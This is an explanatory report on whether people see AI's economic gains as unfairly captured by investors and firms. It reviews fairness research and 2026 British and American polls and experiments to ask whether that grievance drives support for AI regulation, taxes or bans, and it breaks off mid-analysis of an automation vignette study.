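# Perceived fairness of AI's economic gains and public support for AI oversight

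## What makes an economic gain seem unfair, and what oversight can mean

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) hope to earn large profits from it, and many people expect those profits to go mostly to investors, big firms and the rich. Public opinion researchers want to know how that expectation affects people's political demands.

A company might replace its telephone support staff with an AI system and pay the saved wages to shareholders. Someone who thinks this is unfair might want the government to forbid it, or to allow it only if the company pays a tax that supports the former staff. They might also complain without changing their opinion of AI rules. "AI oversight" means any public control over the development or use of AI, from testing rules to bans. It doesn't include a tax that only redistributes money afterwards, and a person can want either one without the other.

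### What buyers and workers think a firm owes them

Perceived fairness is a person's judgement of whether a gain, or the way someone obtained or shared it, is legitimate. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) provides the classic evidence, from telephone surveys in 1984 and 1985 that asked randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver how fair various business decisions were. In one question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82% called the increase unfair.

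The three researchers call the rule behind such answers dual entitlement. Under this rule, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms they know, usually the latest price, rent or wage, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may not raise its profit above that level by worsening the other side's terms, but if something threatens that profit, it may pass on the whole loss. So 77% of respondents thought a 5% wage cut was unfair when the company was making money, but only 32% did when it was losing money.

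A worker's claim to their current wage does not pass to a replacement. In another pair of questions, unemployment has risen and a photocopying shop that pays its employee $9 an hour could now hire someone at $7. If the owner cuts the current employee's wage to $7, 83% of respondents call it unfair. If that employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, 27% do. None of these questions involved a machine, but they suggest that a firm that replaces workers with software as they retire will cause less anger than one that dismisses them.

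The main gain AI offers business is lower costs, and respondents were split on whether a firm can fairly keep such savings. Asked about a factory that leaves its price unchanged after the cost of making a table falls by $20, 53% called this acceptable and 47% unfair. A gain is more likely to seem unfair when it comes from worsening the terms someone already has, and people can easily disagree about whether AI's gains come about this way.

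This evidence has limits. Each question went to roughly 90 to 200 people, all in two Canadian cities, and a photocopying shop is very different from an AI company with customers all over the world. Kahneman and colleagues also point out that people judge fairness against familiar terms because those terms are normal, not because they are just. Terms that seem unfair at first can become the new standard. Anger about AI's profits could fade in the same way, without any policy.

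The economist Dani Rodrik applied the argument to politics in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2017; published in a journal in 2018). He asked why voters attack trade so much more than automation, when most studies attribute a larger share of the fall in American manufacturing jobs to automation. He answered, "What arouses popular opposition is not inequality per se, but perceived unfairness." In his thought experiment, Harry and John own competing businesses. Harry wins, and John and his employees lose their jobs. Harry may have won by working hard and inventing new techniques, by finding a better supplier in Germany, by using a supplier in Bangladesh that runs twelve-hour shifts in hazardous conditions, or by bringing Bangladeshi workers to the United States and breaking domestic labour law. Harry gains more than John loses in each case, so the cases look alike to an economist.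 Rodrik reports, without giving percentages, that most audiences accept the hard work and the German supplier but object to the other two.

In support, Rodrik cites a similar argument that the psychologists Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom published in 2017. People tend to prefer equal shares within a small group, but they choose an unequal distribution when researchers ask them what would be ideal for a whole country. The psychologists conclude that there is no evidence that people mind economic inequality itself, and that they mind the unfairness that often accompanies it.

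People disagree about which economic gains are unfair. According to *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), written for a British review of inequality, people judge whether an inequality is fair by its source, but they disagree about what the source is. *What Is Fair?* (2024) finds that they also disagree about principle. In a large American experiment, people differed widely over whether equal pay for equal performance matters more than higher pay for higher performance when they could not have both. Many gave up substantial sums of their own money to get the outcome they preferred.

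People may disagree about which Harry an AI company resembles. Someone who sees clever engineers with a better product may see the hard-working Harry, while a novelist whose books were used as training data without payment may see the Harry who wins by ignoring rules that bind John. Rodrik put technology on the acceptable side. In 2017 he saw no populists campaigning against automation, and thought new machines had mostly stopped raising this kind of fairness concern since the Luddites smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. In *A Primer on Trade and Inequality* (2024), he still held that trade raises fairness concerns in ways that domestic markets do not. If he is right, people need some further reason to resent AI, such as a suspicion that AI companies ignore rules that others must follow.

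### Grievance, fear for one's job and fear of dangerous AI

A grievance is the belief that others are gaining unfairly at the expense of oneself or one's group. It is easy to confuse with two other worries about AI, losing work to it and its being used to cause harm. A nurse with a secure job may resent AI companies for getting rich on other people's writing. A translator may expect to lose work to AI but consider it only bad luck. A contented owner of AI shares may still fear that an AI system will help somebody build a weapon.

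Surveys on trade suggest that people do hold such views separately. Rodrik cites evidence that supporters of "fair trade" overlap with the people who campaign against job losses but are not the same group. There is a hint of the same separation in views on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulating it more, while occupation made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that threatened workers drive the demand for rules, although Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about jobs may instead be similar across occupations. "Risk" is also ambiguous, since a respondent who calls AI risky could be thinking of a lost job or an accident.

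### Four places a grievance can lead

*Safety regulation* means rules meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, such as requirements for testing before release, licensing or incident reporting. These rules do not govern who gets the money, so if grievance raises support for them, it must do so indirectly. Perhaps people want to rein in a company they resent by any available means, or perhaps they distrust what a seemingly unfair company says about its own product.

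A *ban* prohibits developing, building or using something, either permanently or for a limited time (a moratorium). It ends an unfair gain by eliminating the gain entirely, including any part that would have reached the public as lower prices.

A *compensation policy* helps or pays people who lose from AI, for example through retraining, benefits or a dividend, without changing the technology. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates targeted payments from general ones. Targeted payments might go to authors whose copyrighted works companies used in training, or to communities with higher utility bills. General payments would fund education, retraining and infrastructure. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes some workers more productive and can replace others. AI raises the first group's wages and lowers the second group's in absolute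 terms. But total output grows, so a transfer between the groups can leave everybody better off. The tax that funds this transfer starts at zero and rises as the replaceable workers' wages fall. Because the money in this model comes from other workers, the transfer may not satisfy people whose complaint is about shareholders.

A robot tax is a tax on firms that replace workers with machines or software. It raises money that could go to people who lose out, and it also discourages firms from replacing workers.

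The last possibility is *no effect on AI policy*, which includes cases where people get angry at somebody else. Wu (2022), in *Misattributed blame?*, used a nationally representative American survey from 2016 and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favour restrictions on immigration. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, suggest that voters might misplace the blame because technological change is complex and hard to see, because stories about "us" and foreigners come more naturally to people than stories about software, and because some politicians find it more rewarding to talk about trade or immigration. Misplaced blame can weaken demand for the policies that would help. All this rests on an older wave of automation, however, and AI companies could be easier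 to blame than factory robots because the companies and their bosses are famous.

### Restrict it, share it, or leave it

Researchers have reason to expect quite different things of a public that resents AI's profits.

People who think AI's gains are unfair might want the technology restricted. People will give up money to punish unfairness, as Kahneman and colleagues found both in the laboratory and in telephone surveys. A majority of their participants preferred to lose $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. In another experiment, about three-quarters of the students chose to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated somebody else fairly, rather than split $12 with one who had not. Such people might support a ban even if they expected it to slow growth. Self-interest could also lead people to favour restrictions. Rodrik observes that the winners from a trade agreement promise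 compensation while they need the losers' consent, but have little reason to pay once the agreement has passed. He thinks this largely describes what happened with Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers hurt by imports. Anyone who expects the same of AI companies has good reason to ask for limits now rather than wait for compensation.

The public might instead want the gains shared. In another question from the Canadian surveys, a store finds one last Cabbage Patch doll, a craze at the time, a week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder. 74% of respondents judged this unfair, but only 21% did when told that the proceeds would go to UNICEF. If people see AI's profits the same way, they should be happy to leave the technology running and redirect the proceeds.

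A large US survey found partly similar results. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents whether gains for some people tend to come at the expense of others. This belief resembles grievance but doesn't include the judgement that the gain is unfair. People who held it more strongly were more in favour of redistribution, and they also wanted tighter limits on immigration. These findings don't settle whether AI would attract support for redistribution or for restriction.

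The remaining view is that policy opinions are too settled to change. People may get them from their party or their general outlook on government, so a new complaint about a company changes little beyond their opinion of that company. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), a four-country experiment by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, information changed how fair people thought automation was but not which policies they wanted. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements on AI was closely related to political alignment and to whether people thought current policy was adequate. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for AI regulation across their seven countries, which included Germany. So if opinions on AI rules are hard to change,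 party politics may not be the reason.

A person can want both a tax and a ban, and some of the disagreement between these views may result from the options the survey offered.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

An ordinary survey can show that people who think AI's gains are unfairly shared are more likely to support AI regulation, but not that this belief is the reason for their support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 1,000 people distrust powerful institutions in general. Among the distrustful, 80% think AI's gains are unfairly shared and 80% want AI regulated. Among the trusting, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that the two opinions are unrelated within each half, so people who think the gains are unfairly shared are no more likely to support regulation than others in the same half.

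| Invented group | People | Want AI regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, with a grievance | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Distrustful, without a grievance | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Trusting, with a grievance | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Trusting, without a grievance | 400 | 80 (20%) |

If we ignore trust and compare people only by whether they have a grievance, 340 of the 500 with one want regulation (68%), compared with 160 of the 500 without one (32%). Distrust produced all of this 36-point gap, so the same number of people would want AI regulated if nobody had a grievance.

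It is unclear whether distrust works this way. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either governments or technology firms, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But their analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was, so it could easily miss distrust that works by making AI look risky. Chinoy and colleagues' results held up when they controlled for general trust in other people and several other beliefs, but researchers can only control for what they have measured. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see, so each group has a similar mix of distrustful and trusting people.

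In a *vignette experiment*, randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short story and then answer the same questions. The photocopying shop is an early example, since the researchers never gave both versions to the same person. For AI, one group might read that a firm automates its support desk and pays the savings to shareholders, and another that it splits them between shareholders and staff. Any difference in the answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the change in the story. The weakness is that people are judging a story, and someone who calls the firm unfair has not said what the government should do about it or voted on it.

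A *conjoint experiment* randomly varies many features at once and asks respondents which of the resulting profiles, often shown in pairs, they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or private companies, and was either national or international. They measured how much each feature mattered by itself by averaging over all the combinations. People chose proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% against 44%). That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. None of the three features concerned who receives AI's profits, so the experiment can't show whether anyone wants safety put first because they feel cheated.

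An *information experiment* gives facts or a message to a random part of the sample and compares their answers with everyone else's. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experimental studies by Baobao Zhang on the threat of automation. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. This may be because policy views are settled, because the message was weak, or because people already knew it. Magistro and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jeffrey in which a politically charged message about automation made people more likely to think the resulting inequality unfair, and in turn more willing to support redistribution. In a 2022 study by Ladreit, by contrast, information about automation made people see firms as more justified in automating but did not change their views on redistribution.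 Of these studies, Jeffrey's comes closest to showing that a sense of unfairness changes what people want from government. But the message could also have made readers afraid for their own jobs, and random assignment cannot separate the effects of fear and perceived unfairness because everyone in the treated group read the same message.

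## Who Britons and Americans expect to gain from AI

Polls from 2026 suggest that most people in Britain and the United States expect AI's economic gains to go mainly to people and companies that are already rich. The polls are much less clear about how many people think this is wrong, or want AI regulated because of it.

### The British survey

The most direct question appears in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the first wave of a survey the university will repeat. The polling company Opinium questioned four samples between 16 and 29 April 2026. The main sample, weighted to match the population, was 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over, including 1,215 workers. The others were 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 "employers", the report's term for senior decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 employees.

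Respondents were asked to think about "the economic benefits that artificial intelligence (AI) is expected to generate" and pick which of three statements was closest to their view. Among the public, 65% said the benefits "will mainly go to wealthy investors and large companies". Only 7% thought society would share them fairly, and 6% that they would mainly go to workers whose productivity improves. The other 22% didn't know.

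Workers answered almost exactly like the public, while 55% of young people, 57% of students and 58% of employers (people who make decisions for businesses) expected investors and large companies to take most of the gain. These figures understate the gap between employers and everyone else, because only 7% of employers said they didn't know. Among people who picked one of the three statements, 83% of the public and 62% of employers chose investors and large companies.

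People who gave this answer were predicting who will get the money, not necessarily objecting to it. A pensioner with a lot of technology shares could give the same answer and be delighted. No statement on the list combined the view that investors will gain most with the view that they deserve to because they took the risk. The list also left out customers, who might gain from cheaper or better products.

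Another survey question, closer to a judgement about fairness, was whether workers should get higher pay if AI makes them more productive, or whether employers should be free to keep the financial gains. Among the public, 58% chose higher pay and only 16% said employers should be free to keep the gains. Employers chose higher pay just as often, but 36% of them wanted to be free to keep the gains. Kahneman and colleagues' Canadian respondents were more accepting of a factory that kept its cost savings, but the alternative in that case was a lower price for customers. People may well feel that workers have a stronger claim to gains from their own work.

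Fear for one's own job doesn't fully explain the expectation that investors will gain from AI. Among British workers, 64% expected investors and large companies to get most of the benefits, and 38% were worried about AI replacing them. Even if every worker with that worry shared the expectation, another 26% of all workers would hold it without reporting any worry about their own job. Worry about other people's jobs is harder to rule out, since 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI. Political scientists call this kind of worry sociotropic because it concerns how society as a whole will fare.

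### British answers on regulation and tax

King's College London also gave people pairs of opposing statements about policy. In one pair, 66% of the public wanted AI companies "closely regulated to minimise unintended harm", even if that slowed development and innovation, while 13% wanted companies free to develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm. In another, 53% wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a tax that funds retraining, even if this slowed adoption, while 21% preferred no extra taxes. In a third, 53% thought the government should guarantee retraining and support for displaced workers, while 27% thought individuals should mainly keep their own skills up to date.

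The table shows answers about regulation and tax alongside the expectation that investors and large companies will gain. Figures in brackets exclude people who said they didn't know.

| Group | Investors and large companies will gain | Regulate AI companies closely | Tax firms that replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 65% (83%) | 66% (84%) | 53% (72%) |
| Workers | 64% (80%) | 65% (80%) | 53% (69%) |
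| Young people | 55% (71%) | 57% (72%) | 53% (65%) |
| University students | 57% (64%) | 63% (70%) | 55% (63%) |
| Employers | 58% (62%) | 66% (69%) | 49% (53%) |

Excluding "don't know" answers, the five groups fall in the same order on all three questions, which is consistent with the idea that grievance drives demand for rules. When those answers are included, employers seem not to fit this idea, because they are less likely than the public to expect investors to gain but just as likely to want close regulation.

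The matching order could arise because the belief that investors will gain makes people want regulation and taxes, or because some groups simply like AI more. For example, 43% of students agree that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. The matching order is weak evidence because there are only five groups, and the workers are part of the public sample. It also can't show that the individuals who expect investors to gain are the ones who want rules.

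Employers' answers also show self-interest. Among those with an opinion, 84% of the public and 69% of employers support close regulation. The gap is wider for the tax, which employers would pay: 72% of the public support it, compared with 53% of employers. King's College London's press release, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), reports majorities for the tax "across all groups", but the slides put employers' support at 49%.

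Two of the academics quoted in that release seem to disagree about what the public wants. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, said that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, said the public's instinct was to move more carefully, with most people favouring regulation and job protection over fast adoption. The question's wording allows both readings, because someone who chooses regulation "even if" it slows development accepts a delay in exchange for safety but may not want the delay itself. Questions that directly offer a slowdown or a halt test whether people want one.

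### American expectations and the "rigged" economy

Americans seem about as doubtful as Britons that AI's gains will spread widely. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 8% thought it very likely, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But a person who expected AI to make nine out of ten people richer could still answer "unlikely", because the question was about gains for everyone.

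YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that young adults were more likely than older people to expect everyone to gain from AI, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. This suggests that fear for one's job and the belief that the gains will be badly shared are different attitudes, since otherwise young adults should have been higher on both or lower on both.

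King's College London compared its British results on inequality with a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults. In these surveys, 51% of the British public and 55% of Americans agreed that more use of AI would lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society". The statement combines two predictions, so some people who agreed may expect only one of them. A Johns Hopkins University survey also found that about six in ten Americans expect AI to widen inequality.

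Many Americans also suspect the companies' motives. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have thought the companies were seeking both power and these advances.

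The political research firm Blue Rose Research has tried hardest to connect AI with a wider sense of unfairness. In its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, it argues that voters see the cost of living and the rise of AI as one threat from an already rigged system that uses new technology against them. Its main evidence is that 64% of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite".

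This figure comes from a survey question that 6,265 people answered on 8 and 9 December 2025. Respondents chose between two descriptions of America, neither of which mentioned AI. In the first, the country is rigged, and only big companies and rich people, who "play by their own set of rules", can get ahead. In the second, things are mostly fair for everyone, and people who work hard and play by the rules can get ahead. Each description combines a claim about fairness with a claim about who can succeed, so neither fully matches the view of someone who thinks the rich cheat but hard work still pays off.

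In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for the group America Is All In, Blue Rose Research also uses the 64% figure as evidence that trust in institutions has collapsed. That may be the better reading, and it complicates the argument about AI, because general distrust could explain both suspicion of AI companies and support for regulation.

A question from 11 March 2026, with 6,594 respondents, does concern AI. It asked which of two things should be the government's more important priority in managing AI's growth:

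- Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even at the cost of "limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit".
- Incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating so that the country outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs".

58% chose the first option, 20% the second, and 22% weren't sure. This is weak evidence of majority support for limiting AI profits, because the first option also contains new jobs and health care, which are popular by themselves, and the second contains job losses, which are not. Neither option suits someone who wants both generous help for workers and incentives for companies. The firm's question on profits has a similar flaw, since the statement that 55% chose says both that tech companies shouldn't make unlimited profits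 from AI and that they should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. One can easily believe the second part without the first.

Blue Rose Research is also not a neutral pollster. Its job advertisement *Analytics Manager* describes its customers as "the most important progressive organizations in the country", and the job involves clients who campaign on AI policy. The last substantive slide of its deck on affordability compares more than a thousand political videos by how much they increase support for Democrats. AI-specific populism does best on this measure, but the slide does not show how the videos affect support for AI rules.

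The harshest criticism comes from *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the pro-technology think tank ITIF. It calls the survey's choices "false and tendentious dichotomies" and argues, rightly, that the question about workers and tech companies assumes that one side must lose for the other to win. ITIF also accuses the firm of priming people with talk of a rigged economy and then treating their agreement as confirmation. That charge is weaker, because the talk of technology stacking the deck comes from the firm's summary slide, and the printed question clearly let people say that America is mostly fair.

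Among 2024 voters, 88% of those who chose Kamala Harris thought America was rigged for the elite, compared with 41% of Trump voters, a gap of 47 points. The gap was only 17 points on policy, with 67% of Harris voters and 50% of Trump voters favoring help for displaced workers over incentives for tech companies. The questions come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but many Trump voters who don't think the system is rigged still seem to want the government to put workers first. Believing the system is rigged may lead some people to support that policy, but people evidently have other reasons for supporting it too.

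Given a choice of government responses to AI job losses, 54% wanted the government to ensure that new jobs were available, 17% wanted it to give people money directly, and 15% wanted it to stay out.

### Demand for regulation without pessimism

If grievance does make people want AI regulated, it is one of many possible reasons. A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gives the best indication of how much the other reasons leave for grievance to explain. The center interviewed 1,330 US adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% too much.

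Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down these answers by how people expected AI to affect the United States over the next ten years. The last column of the table is each group's size multiplied by its share saying "too little", which shows how much of the total demand comes from each group.

| Expected impact on the US | Share of adults | Say "too little" regulation | Such people per 100 adults |
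|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 3 |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 47% | 5 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 18 |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 79% | 16 |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 18 |

People who are more pessimistic about AI are more likely to want regulation, and the share saying "too little" almost doubles from the top row to the bottom. But of the 65 people in every 100 who want more done, only about 34 are in the two pessimistic groups. About 26 expect AI's effects to be balanced or good, and about 5 aren't sure what to expect. If everybody answered like the people who expect balanced effects, 57% would still say the government had done too little, 8 points below the actual figure.

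The figure for the most optimistic group is unreliable because it rests on only 84 people. After allowing for the survey's weighting, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way, so the difference between 43% and 47% is too small to be meaningful. Oddly, 12% of the most pessimistic people said the government had done too *much* to regulate AI, a higher share than in any other group. Some of them may distrust the government as much as they distrust AI.

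Pessimism about AI's impact isn't the same as grievance. An optimist might expect AI to make the country much richer but resent that the new wealth will go to a few companies. Some of the optimists who want more regulation could feel this way, but the Annenberg data can't identify them.

When the centre repeated the question in June and July, 68% said "too little", not a statistically significant change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's second *Artificial Intelligence* report (2026) also divides people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it. The two groups differed less on regulation, with 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users saying the government had done too little. In the Johns Hopkins survey, daily users of AI also wanted rules for it.

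### What people mean by "regulation"

American support for regulation varies by several points with the wording of the question. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% thought the government should do more to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, slightly more than the 65% to 68% who told Annenberg that the government had done too little. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, 57% wanted AI "significantly regulated", 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted it kept to a minimum. The Verasight result could be accurately reported as 91% support for regulating AI, or as 43% who don't think it needs significant regulation.

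The samples differ as well as the questions, so wording alone can't explain these gaps. Blue Rose Research's slides offer a cleaner comparison of wording, from what appears to be a single survey in January 2026. In it, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, but 44% were optimistic about AI's "future development". The published shares for the first question add up to only 86%, so the slide seems to leave out some answers, which could explain part of the difference. ITIF accuses the firm of burying the 44% figure, although it is on the same slide as the more pessimistic figures.

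None of these questions specifies what regulation would involve, so respondents might be thinking of safety tests, protection for workers, or rules about children's use of chatbots. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies that develop it, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. So at least some of the voters who want AI significantly regulated would still leave the main responsibility for safety with the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in their seven countries preferred government to private regulation of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace, where a dispute over AI's gains is most likely to start.

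### The missing comparison

No pollster appears to have published a table showing whether people who expect investors to gain from AI are more likely to want it regulated.

The British totals don't show whether people who expect investors and large companies to gain from AI are more likely to want it closely regulated. 65% of the public expect those gains and 66% want close regulation, so anywhere between 31% and 65% could hold both views. If 65% did, everybody who expects investors to gain would also want close regulation, and almost nobody else would. If 31% did, fewer than half of those who expect investors to gain would want close regulation, while everybody else would. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 43% would hold both.

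Academic studies of support for regulation haven't filled the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis didn't include who people thought would profit from AI. An older study, *What governs attitudes towards AI*, comes somewhat closer, finding that egalitarian values were among the important drivers of attitudes to AI. But people can hold egalitarian values without having any opinion about who will profit from AI. The study also found that the benefits people saw in AI affected their views on using it but not on governing it, which is consistent with the Annenberg survey, where many optimists want more regulation.

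King's College London could produce the missing table from data it already has, because the same 2,000 people answered both questions.

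## An experiment on the fairness of automating a factory

Even that table would only show that the two opinions go together. In March 2022, Magistro and colleagues tried to change how fair automation seemed by showing a story about a factory to 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (the four national totals they report add up to 7,924). The survey company Cint recruited people to quotas for age, gender and region, with a smaller share of over-65s than in the population because the researchers were mainly interested in people of working age.

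OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. The story is about "a new computer-based productivity-improving technology", and AI comes up in only one version, where some of the firm's new staff specialise in it. People may judge AI differently from factory machinery. The same team has since studied attitudes to AI and offshoring.

### Three accounts of one decision

A sixth of the participants read only about the downsides of automation. In this version, management at a manufacturing firm in the reader's country is introducing the new technology to lower production costs, which puts assembly and factory jobs at risk. An employee of 20 years calls the change devastating and says that up to 150 people will lose their jobs and the rest will have to accept lower wages.

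Another sixth read a vaguer account with good and bad news, in which production costs will fall, the firm's prices could fall too, and the firm will gain some jobs and lose others.

The remaining two-thirds read a longer introduction and then saw four tables of figures. Each table compared the firm before and after the change, with the "after" values varying at random. In the American and Canadian version, the firm starts with 200 skilled workers on $100,000 a year and 200 unskilled workers on $30,000. Afterwards:

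- The product costs the same, 20% less or 50% less.
- The firm has 200, 250 or 350 skilled workers, on $125,000 or $150,000.
- It has 150 or 50 unskilled workers, on $25,000 or $20,000.

The product was a car, a plane, a smartphone or a vaccine.

Everyone then rated the statement "The company's decision to introduce the new technology is fair" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who saw tables rated it after each one. The average rating was 3.23 for the costs-only story, 3.68 for the vague account and 3.37 for the tables.

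The researchers did not expect the vague account to score higher than the tables. They suggest that its readers imagined a better deal than the average table offered. In that table, the price fell by 21%, the firm gained 67 skilled jobs and lost 100 unskilled ones, skilled pay rose by 38% and unskilled pay fell by 25%. To support their explanation, they note that the most generous tables (half price, 350 skilled jobs and 150 unskilled ones) scored 3.60, close to the vague account. But every table also included a pay cut, which the vague account never mentioned. Most of Kahneman and colleagues' Canadian respondents thought it unfair for a profitable firm to cut wages, so the pay cuts alone might explain the tables' lower scores.

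The 0.45-point gap between the vague account and the costs-only story is equally hard to explain. The costs-only story includes a distressed employee, a number of job losses and a pay cut, and it leaves out cheaper products and new jobs. Any of these differences could have mattered. Every group also read something, so the gap could mean that the vague account made automation seem fairer, that the costs-only story made it seem less fair, or both. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues made the vague account the control group in an early plan for the study, set out in *Automation and AI Research Project*.

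### Cheaper products and who keeps the savings

Of the features in the tables, price affected the fairness score most. Averaged over the other features, the score was 3.19 when the price stayed the same, 3.44 when it fell by 20% and 3.52 when it halved.

Jobs and wages had smaller effects, according to the online appendix by Magistro and colleagues. Adding 150 skilled jobs raised the fairness score by 0.10 points. Cutting 150 unskilled jobs instead of 50 lowered it by 0.08, and paying the remaining unskilled workers $25,000 instead of $20,000 raised it by 0.08. Halving the price therefore raised perceived fairness about four times as much as sparing 100 unskilled workers. Paying skilled workers $150,000 instead of $125,000 made no difference, and neither did the firm's product.

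This comparison depends on the values the researchers chose. Halving the price of a car is a large change, and no table included a comparable gain for workers. Every version of the firm dismissed at least 50 unskilled workers and cut the pay of those who stayed. If people mainly object to a firm worsening the terms its workers already have, as Kahneman and colleagues argued, then every table included what they mainly object to, and only its severity varied. The experiment can't show how people would rate a firm that automated without harming any of its workers.

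The price result is still the closest the study comes to addressing who captures the gain from automation. Everyone who saw the tables had read that the technology would lower production costs. If the price stays the same, the firm keeps the savings, and if it falls, customers get some of them. According to the appendix, the unchanged price could represent a firm that faces little competition and chooses not to cut its price, or one whose price is slow to adjust. Participants saw neither explanation.

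The scores fit the idea that people want a firm to share its savings. About three-quarters of the effect of halving the price came from the first 20%, as if it mattered more that customers got something than how much they got. But people may also have favored a firm that makes things cheaper for them personally. In the United States, price was the only feature that affected the score. Comparing products could help separate the two explanations. Hardly anyone buys a plane, so if people care about their own spending, a price cut should affect the score less when the firm makes planes than when it makes smartphones. The published results average over all the products, so they don't show whether it did.

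The averages also include people who hadn't taken in the figures. After the first table, participants answered questions about how much cheaper the product had become and how many workers the firm had before and after. Halving the price raised the fairness score by 0.44 points among those who got everything right, but had no effect among those who got everything wrong.

Even with no price cut, the average of 3.19 is slightly on the "fair" side of the scale. The Canadian answers about a factory that kept its cost savings also leaned toward "fair".

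The tables included no information about profits, dividends or owners, and it isn't obvious from the figures that the owners did well. In the average table, the firm's wage bill (jobs multiplied by wages) rises from $26 million to about $39 million, while the price falls by a fifth. Skilled workers' total pay rises from $20 million to about $37 million, and unskilled workers' total pay falls from $6 million to a little over $2 million. The visible winners are customers and well-paid specialists, so someone who resents investors for getting rich from AI would find little to object to. Testing that grievance would require a story that keeps jobs, wages and prices the same and varies what the shareholders get.

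### Eight policies that did not move

Participants also rated eight government policies from 1 to 5. The table below shows the average rating among people who read the costs-only story and how far the other two groups' averages differed from it.

| Statement | Costs only | Vague account | Tables of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's decision is fair | 3.23 | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Retrain workers for new jobs | 4.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
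| Spend more to support laid-off workers | 3.66 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Admit fewer unskilled immigrants for work | 3.55 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pay every adult a basic income | 3.54 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Tax companies that replace workers with machines and robots | 3.51 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Pay to retain displaced workers and guarantee them jobs | 3.50 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Raise trade barriers | 3.27 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
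| Admit fewer skilled immigrants for work | 3.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |

Both fairness differences are statistically significant, but none of the sixteen policy differences is. The researchers had predicted that the costs-only story would increase support for protecting jobs and that the tables would increase support for retraining, but neither prediction held. Retraining was the most popular policy whatever people had read.

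Splitting the data by country gives 64 comparisons, two of them statistically significant. After reading the vague account, Americans were less supportive of social spending and Canadians were less supportive of trade barriers. Chance alone would produce about three such results in 64 tests, so these two are weak evidence of a real effect.

None of the eight policies is a safety regulation or a ban. Only the robot tax would discourage a firm from doing what the firm in the story did. The early plan also had a ninth option, "Do nothing", which would have helped identify people who object to automation but don't want the government involved. The published article omits it.

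People who saw the tables rated the policies just once, after the fourth table. So although a price cut made automation seem fairer, the researchers didn't test whether it also changed what people wanted from government.

### Why support for the policies stayed the same

Magistro and colleagues think people's policy preferences are "relatively sticky". They may be right, but there are other possible explanations, and we can partly test one of them using the published figures.

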